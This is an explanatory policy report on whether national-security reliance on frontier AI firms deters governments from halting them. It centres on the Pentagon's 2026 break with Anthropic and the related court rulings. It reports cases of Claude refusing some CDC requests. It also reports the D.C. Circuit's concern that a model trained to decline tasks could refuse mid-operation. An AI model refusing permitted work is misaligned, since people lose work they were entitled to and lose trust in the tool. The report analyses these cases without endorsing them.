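# National-security reliance on frontier AI firms and governments' willingness to halt them

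## What it means to halt an AI developer, and who can order it

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments are both their regulators and their customers. As regulators, governments hold, or are considering, legal powers to stop a company from training or releasing a model. As customers, they buy the same company's models for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The US government acted in both roles within one week in 2026. On June 5 President Donald Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs the national-security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On June 12 the Department of Commerce reportedly placed export controls on two such models, both made by Anthropic. Eleven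 months earlier, Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By October Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, was promising export controls against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The question is whether a government that depends on these models would be willing to stop the companies that make them.

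### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, so which companies qualify changes over time. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. It lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China among the other companies working on such models.

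A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Staff then train the model further to develop particular skills and to refuse dangerous requests, and test what it can do. The company then releases it, usually by giving customers access over the internet while keeping the weights on machines it owns or rents.

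In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that the most capable systems took months to train and used a large fraction of a company's computing power. Only a few companies could attempt such a run, once or twice a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 (2019). Belfield expected the cost of a single run to reach billions of dollars and then tens of billions. He thinks this concentration helps regulators, because a government has only five to ten companies to watch and their data centres are hard to hide. But it also means that a government that stops one of these companies has few others to buy from.

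### Four things a government can do

A halt is a binding government order that stops a developer from doing something. A pause is a stop of limited length, whoever decides on it, so a company can pause without a government order.

A training halt stops developers from making new models but leaves those already in use running. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, would halt training of every system above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). It would also keep finished but unreleased systems off the market. Nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do until it exists, so a regulator stopping a run in advance has to rely on a proxy, usually the amount of computation. Belfield nonetheless thinks that prior approval could in time become normal for training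 runs, as it is for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

A deployment halt stops the release or use of a model that already exists, as when a regulator reads a new model's test results and forbids the company to offer it. Officials then have evidence about the actual model, and they can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing release. The drawback is that the weights already exist, so they can be stolen, and the company's own staff can go on using the model unless the order forbids it. The FRONTIER Act, another bill, seems to have been written with this in mind. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in an emergency.

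A government can also restrict who may use a model. The export order of June 2026 required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In practice, a restriction on some users became a deployment halt for all. That account mentions no limit on training new models.

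Exclusion from government purchasing is the mildest of the four for the public but can be the most awkward for the government. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which bars it from some or all defence work. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else, so an exclusion falls outside the definition of a halt. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of its Claude models afterwards, alongside caution among government contractors. The exclusion shows that officials will sometimes give up a product they have been using, but not that they would deny it to everyone.

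### Powers in force at the end of 2026

The table sets out the main powers in the United States and the European Union.

| Power | Who holds it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Who may use a model; in June 2026 the result was a deployment halt. Chip controls also limit training by Chinese companies |
| US procurement exclusions | The president; the Secretary of Defense | Government purchasing only |
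| Defense Production Act | The president | Production for defence and, in 2024, reporting of safety tests; no direct halt |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | European Commission, since August 2026 | Deployment halt, within the EU market |
| US state laws, such as California's | State authorities | Disclosure, incident reports and fines; no approval before training |

The table lists no express power for an American official to stop a training run at home. The closest is the export control on chips, which has a foreign target. Under a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and certain other places. BIS can also require a licence by notifying a party that particular chips carry an unacceptable risk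 of being used this way (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). These controls could hold up a Chinese developer's training run in a Malaysian data centre, but not an American developer's run in Texas.

However, the November rule removed a listed control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, part of a Biden-era regulation that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Only a month earlier, officials had threatened to use export controls against uncooperative developers. Without a standing, published rule on weights, controls now depend on officials' discretion, which Commerce does not exercise alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that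 the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Identifying who would decide on a halt therefore requires looking beyond the agency that issues the order.

Within the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models under agreements with developers but has no authority to restrict the models. BIS, also in the department, has that authority, but model evaluation is not its main business. To address this mismatch, the Atlantic Council proposes letting BIS act only on a written finding from the evaluators.

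The Defense Production Act is in the table mostly because people keep proposing it. Congress passed it in 1950 to mobilise industry for war, and *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how it has since become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. In January 2024 the Biden administration was using it to make AI developers report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump rescinded the executive order behind that requirement a year later. In November 2026 defence officials discussed using the Act to put pressure on the board of the chip designer Nvidia in a dispute over its chief executive. The idea was to force the company to shift production towards military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, which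 relays a Washington Post report. Using the Act this way on an AI developer might take up computing capacity that the company wanted for training. But it is a power for getting more out of a supplier, and most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it.

The European Commission's power is closer to an ordinary regulator's. Under the EU AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, a legal category that includes frontier models, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the provider for refusing. The order would bind the provider only within the EU market.

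American states including California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and its attorney general can seek fines. New York's RAISE Act is largely similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Neither law requires developers to ask permission before training a model.

The table omits the accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026, because the accord gives nobody the power to stop anything. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors by the end of the year and an independent committee that is to meet by January 31, 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding.

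### Executive Order 14409

The administration's main statement on pre-release control is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US signals-intelligence agency, uses those measurements to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

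The order's text stops short of ruling out mandatory licensing, although people often describe it that way, as The Standard does. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models, so an official cannot use section 3 as the basis for a licensing scheme. But section 5 leaves intact whatever authority an agency already has by law, and ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce turned to its export powers. The order expresses a policy against general licensing but does not take away any power to halt a particular model.

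Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, goes further and argues that a licensing system already exists in practice. He cites the June export order and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said on June 26 that it was limiting the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* makes a similar complaint that no specific statute or predetermined set of rules binds the executive when it penalises an AI company.

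"Licensing" is probably too strong a word on this evidence. Officials held back releases at two companies within a month, which is much more than "voluntary" suggests, but two cases do not establish that every developer must wait for consent. The framework's text might settle the point, but the administration had still not published it in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. The GPT-5.6 episode also makes it harder to measure a government's willingness to act. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no halt in the strict sense, and a count of formal orders would miss it.

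### The claim in three parts

The claim that national-security reliance protects AI developers from a halt bundles together three propositions, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Governments rely on frontier developers. Reliance means what a state would lose if a firm stopped supplying it, and how long a replacement would take. Large contracts do not prove it. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on its classified systems, with Anthropic left out, and a buyer with eight suppliers may be able to replace one of them quickly.

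2. Reliance lowers governments' willingness to halt those developers. Officials can also hold back because they think a model is safe, or because they dislike regulation in general, so inaction by itself proves little. The June order is an obvious difficulty for this proposition, although it fell on a company that the Department of Defense was already trying to remove from its systems.

3. Without willingness, the legal power secures nothing. This could be false even if governments are reluctant, because a developer may give way to a power that nobody has used against it. It only has to think that officials might.

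## What it means for a military to rely on an AI firm

How much a military relies on a supplier depends on what it would lose without that supplier and how long replacement would take. The price of a contract doesn't measure either of these. A base can spend heavily on catering for years without relying on its caterer, because it can find another within days.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense signed contracts in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude. He called this a mistake regardless of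 the department's later dispute with Anthropic. Of the four companies, only Anthropic would have been hard to lose, even though all four contracts had the same ceiling.

### Three ways to depend on a developer

A military may depend on the model it runs today, on the next model, or on what the developer knows about both. A halt would affect each kind of dependence differently.

How quickly a military would lose a running service depends on who holds the model's weights. Most customers use a model over the internet, so the company can cut them off at once, either by its own choice or on a government's order. But Anthropic hands Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national-security users, to the department or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see what staff type into it. These facts were undisputed in the litigation over Claude,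 according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov would therefore have kept running even if Anthropic had closed. A training halt would not have interrupted it, and a deployment halt would have done so only if it covered the copies the government already held.

In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

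A military also relies on a firm's next model. This reliance is less visible, and a training halt would disrupt it. To give the department a better Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, because developers cannot patch a model like ordinary software. Cloud providers and the department then test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. The department relied on Anthropic for regular updates of this kind, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's April 8 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A broad training halt could therefore delay repairs as well as improvements. Michael was also worried about future models in September, when he asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model had come from a company that had fallen behind, in an industry where the leader can change from month to month.

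The developer's knowledge of its own models is the hardest of these things to buy elsewhere. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The contract files describe similarly close contact with the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed, was struck by terms under which company engineers work "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing.

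Officials who must judge whether a model is dangerous enough to halt may depend on its maker for much of what they know about it, though they have other sources. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own evaluations of each new Claude model, testing it on prompts that imitate real work and comparing its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. Anthropic also reached a testing agreement under the Biden administration with the AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and took part in an evaluation of what its models reveal about nuclear matters. But much of the government's testing, including early access under Executive Order 14409, depends on the developers' consent.

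### What the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Biddle, the four companies agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes for uses including combat, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now running on the department's classified networks. One contract covers OpenAI's deployment on such a network, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents. A companion article reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI that would rarely refuse a request.

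The files are good evidence that the companies and the military work closely together, but weaker evidence of reliance, since a close partner may still be replaceable. The classified-network agreements of May 2026 were signed by eight companies, or seven according to some reports. That does not necessarily mean the military has eight interchangeable models, because the agreements included services as well as models.

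GenAI.mil, the department's platform for everyday AI use on unclassified systems, is the most widely used of these arrangements. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed. It reportedly has 1.3 million users. Officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent described a tool with narrow uses, so the number of users may overstate the department's dependence on it. One had told his team to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him, partly to make them learn. Another paid for Claude at home and said that it let him do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil he could not connect the model to his inbox or build agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

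On this evidence, a sudden loss of GenAI.mil would inconvenience many people but would not stop many operations. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that helps the military analyse intelligence and find targets, probably matters far more despite having fewer users, so the number of users is a poor guide to a system's importance. Claude ran inside Maven until 2026.

Less is public about the intelligence agencies. They have used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for national-security customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This shows that the agencies had serious uses for the model, but outsiders can only guess how much of their work would stop without it.

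### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best available measure of how much a military relies on a frontier AI developer, because the department had to replace the company's model and officials gave dates for doing so.

Anthropic was the first frontier company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It held a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting. The department had been using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners' platforms since March 2025, and defence contractors had built Claude into their own products.

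Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. The limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the department had regarded the limits as a security risk before 2026.

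The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

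The department argued that elected and appointed officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is accurate, a commander might have had to call a company during an operation, which any military would find hard to accept. The court treated the remark as an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

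On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered every contract for AI services to include the "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers and that none had raised such concerns. He told Amodei that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

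The two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is a danger to keep out of military systems and the other implies that the military cannot do without it. The administration had apparently dropped the second threat, to commandeer Claude, by the Friday of the deadline, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. That threat is some evidence of reliance, because there is little point in commandeering a product that a competitor could soon supply. But it was also a bargaining move, and Hegseth boasted of his other suppliers at the same meeting.

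Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump issued his order to federal agencies. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The United States then went to war with Iran.

The talks continued anyway. On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation, whose only written justification was Michael's four-page memorandum. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract language: "I think we are very close here."

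### Seven months to replace Claude

In his post of February 27, Trump wrote that the government did not need Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Department of Defense and similar agencies six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help in the meantime. Hegseth also said that Anthropic would continue to serve the department for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department had contradicted itself by banning its contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

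Civilian agencies moved much faster. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security put up firewalls against it. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services were told to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

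| User | Status of Anthropic's models | Time since February 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended on its shared platform | Same day |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended | 4 days |
| Treasury | No longer available | About a week |
| Pentagon, classified systems | About 90% moved to other models | 195 days |
| Pentagon as a whole | Use reported as ended | 220 days at most |

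The gap between a week for civilian offices and seven months for the military is a rough measure of how much more deeply Claude was embedded in military systems. However, an agency can switch off a chatbot in an afternoon and leave its staff to work more slowly, so the civilian figures show how long it took to remove Claude, not to replace it.

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven and other Palantir work had moved months earlier, according to Vincent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that by then the department had a September 30 deadline for ending all activity that involved Anthropic.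 On October 5 the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

The department needed about seven months to replace Claude, one more than it had allowed. That is quick for a military that had depended on a single model, particularly during a war. But this was an orderly exit in which Claude kept running until its replacement was ready, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. Because the department never had to manage without a frontier model, the episode gives an estimate of how long replacement takes but almost no indication of how a sudden stop would affect the military. The litigation may also have slowed the work, although the California court's injunction of March 26 left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means.

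Michael, who supplied the 90% figure, had also written the memorandum against Anthropic and had a strong incentive to present the move as a success. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. That one official paid for Claude at home suggests some staff were less keen to give it up. But he was comparing a full commercial product with a restricted government platform, and his complaint was as much about missing features as about the model. Neither man's statement shows whether the military lost capability.

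The disruption also affected other companies. Trade associations for government contractors told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members that had to re-engineer what they sold to the department. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. An inventory of the government's direct contracts with Anthropic would have missed much of this dependence, because a government can also rely on a model that suppliers build into their own products.

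### The government's continued interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were asking for Anthropic's next model. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before making Mythos available outside the company, and it later extended access to government partners. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. According to news reports from about the same time, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were starting to deploy it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on these reports and observed that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work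 this way with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks before. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is even more awkward for the government's position, because the agency is part of the Department of Defense. It is unclear how that use fitted with an order to remove every Anthropic product from the department's systems. The April evidence comes from press accounts and a declaration from Anthropic's side. It does not establish how much either agency used the model or for how long, and it predates the June export order.

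Even with those limits, the episode suggests that a government can end its reliance on a company's current model and soon want the next one. ChatGPT or Grok could take over Claude's existing work on Maven, but the department's migration plan would have been no help in cyber defence if Mythos could do things there that no rival could. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit in October. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of the harm that excluding Anthropic could do. The signatories, who include the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, were asking the court to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic, so this is advocacy, although the Pentagon's interest was real.

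### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. The law at issue there, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that description, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand.

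Lin based part of her reasoning on the government's reliance on Anthropic. Officials had threatened to declare the company essential, had kept negotiating with it after the designation, and were discussing Mythos with it. Lin concluded that people who truly feared sabotage would have done none of these things. Her ruling did not require the department to use Claude, and she said it was free to choose its own supplier.

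The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has a special route of appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. The judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, mostly financial. They weighed this against the burden of forcing the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during an ongoing conflict, presumably the war with Iran. The panel was considering temporary hardship and expressly left the merits for later.

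The April order suggests that military importance may not protect a developer. The judges called the technology vital, but they treated that as a reason to let the department choose its own supplier, so Anthropic gained nothing from its importance. The same deference would presumably help a department that told a court it could not do without a company.

On September 25 the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, on different grounds. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. In his view the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that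 lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a claim by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

A refusal in combat is dangerous only if operations have come to depend on the model's answers, so fearing one is an admission of reliance. That reliance doesn't settle whether the evidence justified removing Claude. Lin, working from much the same record, noted that the refusals at the CDC involved the commercial model and that Anthropic had dealt with them. She also noted that after a company executive reportedly questioned Claude's part in a military operation, Amodei told the department, before the designation, that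 Anthropic did not object. Her reading of these incidents seems more careful, but the two courts were applying different legal tests and could both be right about the law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought this Act also requires malicious intent, and at the hearing in May she had said she saw no evidence of any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive. In its view, the designation had nothing to do with Anthropic's advocacy and resulted from the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

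The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

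For now, the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act remains in force, while the California injunction still blocks the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other agencies from buying Anthropic's products.

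### What the Pentagon gave up, and what it kept

The Pentagon took about seven months, during wartime, to give up the only model it had relied on. This is evidence that a military's dependence on an AI company does not protect the company from being dropped. Hegseth had praised Claude three days before he announced its removal, so he was not discarding a product he thought was poor.

However, the department dropped Anthropic because Claude came with too many limits. Hegseth accepted disruption in order to use AI with fewer restrictions, whereas an official who orders a safety halt gives up capability. The break is evidence that officials will accept the disruption of switching when they believe a supplier is challenging their authority. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so to protect the public from a model they were happy with. It may even be evidence against that, because the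 17 former officials warn that no developer can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

Hegseth could also turn to Google, OpenAI and xAI, which already had Pentagon contracts with the same ceiling as Anthropic's and were still free to train and sell new models. By contrast, an official who halted the whole industry, or a single company whose rivals were far behind, would have to do without the next frontier model. The government did not have to forgo Anthropic's progress either, since the company kept training and offered Mythos to government partners within six weeks of the break.

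Michael concluded that the department should always have several models to choose from. This makes any one company easier to drop, but it leaves the military just as dependent on the industry as a whole.

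## How reliance raises the price of ordering a halt

An official who is considering a halt has to weigh a harm that may never happen against costs that begin on the day of the order. Reliance adds to those costs, and a simple formula shows where. A government that weighs costs against benefits, and considers nothing else, will order a halt only if

p × H > S + R + E

The left side is the expected harm of letting the developer carry on: p is the chance that continuing causes the harm the halt would avert, and H is the size of that harm. The right side is the cost of the halt. S is the loss of services already in use, R is the loss of lead over rivals, and E is the economic and political cost, such as cancelled investment and angry voters. Dividing by H gives the lowest probability at which the government would act, p*:

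p* = (S + R + E) / H

When a military depends heavily on a developer, S is large, so the government has to be surer of the danger before it orders a halt. No cabinet calculates this with real figures, because its members would never agree on p or H. The formula is still useful for seeing which way a change in reliance shifts the decision, and when reliance hardly matters. If H is a catastrophe thousands of times worse than the harm done by a halt, even a tiny p justifies stopping, and the argument is almost entirely about whether the danger is real. Reliance matters most for harms that are serious but not on that scale.

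### One developer or the whole industry

The numbers in this table are invented, and H is 1,000 in every row.

| Who is halted | S | R | E | Total cost | Lowest p for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military's sole supplier | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 5% |
| One of four interchangeable suppliers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 1% |
| All four suppliers | 60 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 12% |

Halting a sole supplier is expensive because nothing is ready to take over its work. With four interchangeable suppliers, staff can switch to another company's model when one is halted, and S falls almost to zero. But halting all four together costs 120, compared with a total of 40 for halting each one separately, because the companies were each other's replacements.

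More suppliers therefore make it easier to halt one company but may make it harder to halt the industry. The second effect depends on whether the military responds to having more suppliers by putting AI into more of its work. The table assumes that it does, so S for all four is double the figure for a sole supplier. If the military used the same amount of AI and only split its orders among more companies, halting them all would be about as hard as before.

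The Pentagon's move away from Claude took it some distance from the first row towards the second, but probably not all the way. Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) describes what the department expected from each of the eight companies it signed in May. Only OpenAI and Google were to supply frontier models. Reflection was to supply open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. SpaceX was to provide connectivity, Nvidia chips, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services the means to run it all at scale. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubt that the department has found an adequate replacement for Claude, although the reports of difficulty they cite date from March, long before the migration ended.

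The table also makes the one-company halt look better than it is by keeping H at 1,000. If the other three companies go on to build the same thing, stopping one of them averts only part of the harm. If it averts a quarter, H falls to 250 and the lowest p rises from 1% to 4%. If it averts a twentieth, the lowest p is 20%, which is higher than for halting all four companies. A one-company halt is therefore easy to justify when the danger is specific to that company, such as poor security around its weights, but hard to justify when the danger comes from a capability that every leading developer will reach within months.

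David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, has commented on both the loss of a single frontier firm and a halt to AI progress as a whole. In November 2025 he said that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place" (Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*). Six months later, after leaving the post, he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). The two statements are consistent. The first was about bankruptcy, but a military that loses a supplier has to replace it whether the supplier went bankrupt or a regulator stopped it.

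### Too big to fail, and too many to fail

A bank is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that the government will rescue it even after promising not to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether the same is true of frontier AI. For that to be the case, an AI disaster would have to be large enough to force an emergency response, and the government would have to regard the industry as critical to the economy or national security. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the second condition is becoming more likely, since administrations of both parties increasingly see the industry that way.

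He worries about what economists call charity hazard, where a company takes less care because it expects public help. This would raise p in the formula. A government's reliance on a developer could then make the developer more dangerous as well as harder to stop.

Others doubt the comparison with banks. Albergotti argues that nothing in the technology industry is too big to fail, because a technology company is mostly a group of talented people who can work elsewhere. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's finance chief suggested a government "backstop" in November 2025 but soon withdrew the remark, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, replied that if winning a race against China is existential, bailouts are the natural endpoint.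 Trout himself notes that a bad enough accident might bring a regulatory backlash instead of a rescue, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

A government can let a bank fail by doing nothing, but it has to act to stop an AI developer, so officials who dislike that choice can put it off.

*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) matches the table more closely. The simplest version of its model has two banks of equal size. If one fails, the other buys it and runs it well, so society loses little. If both fail together, the only buyers are outsiders who would run them badly, so the regulator bails the banks out whenever that costs less than selling to outsiders. The regulator would like to promise not to bail them out, but once both have failed, it is better off breaking the promise. The banks know this and make the same kinds of investment, so that if they fail, they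 fail together.

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, when one bank is larger than the other, the smaller bank has the stronger incentive to follow the other's choices. They cite research showing that, before the debt crisis of 1982–84, American regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large banks when lending to developing countries.

Extrapolated from banking to AI, the theory suggests that a smaller developer is safer from a halt if it takes the same risks as the leaders at the same time, because officials would then have to stop all of them or none. Developers have many commercial reasons to copy each other, and there is no evidence that any of them does so to avoid regulators.

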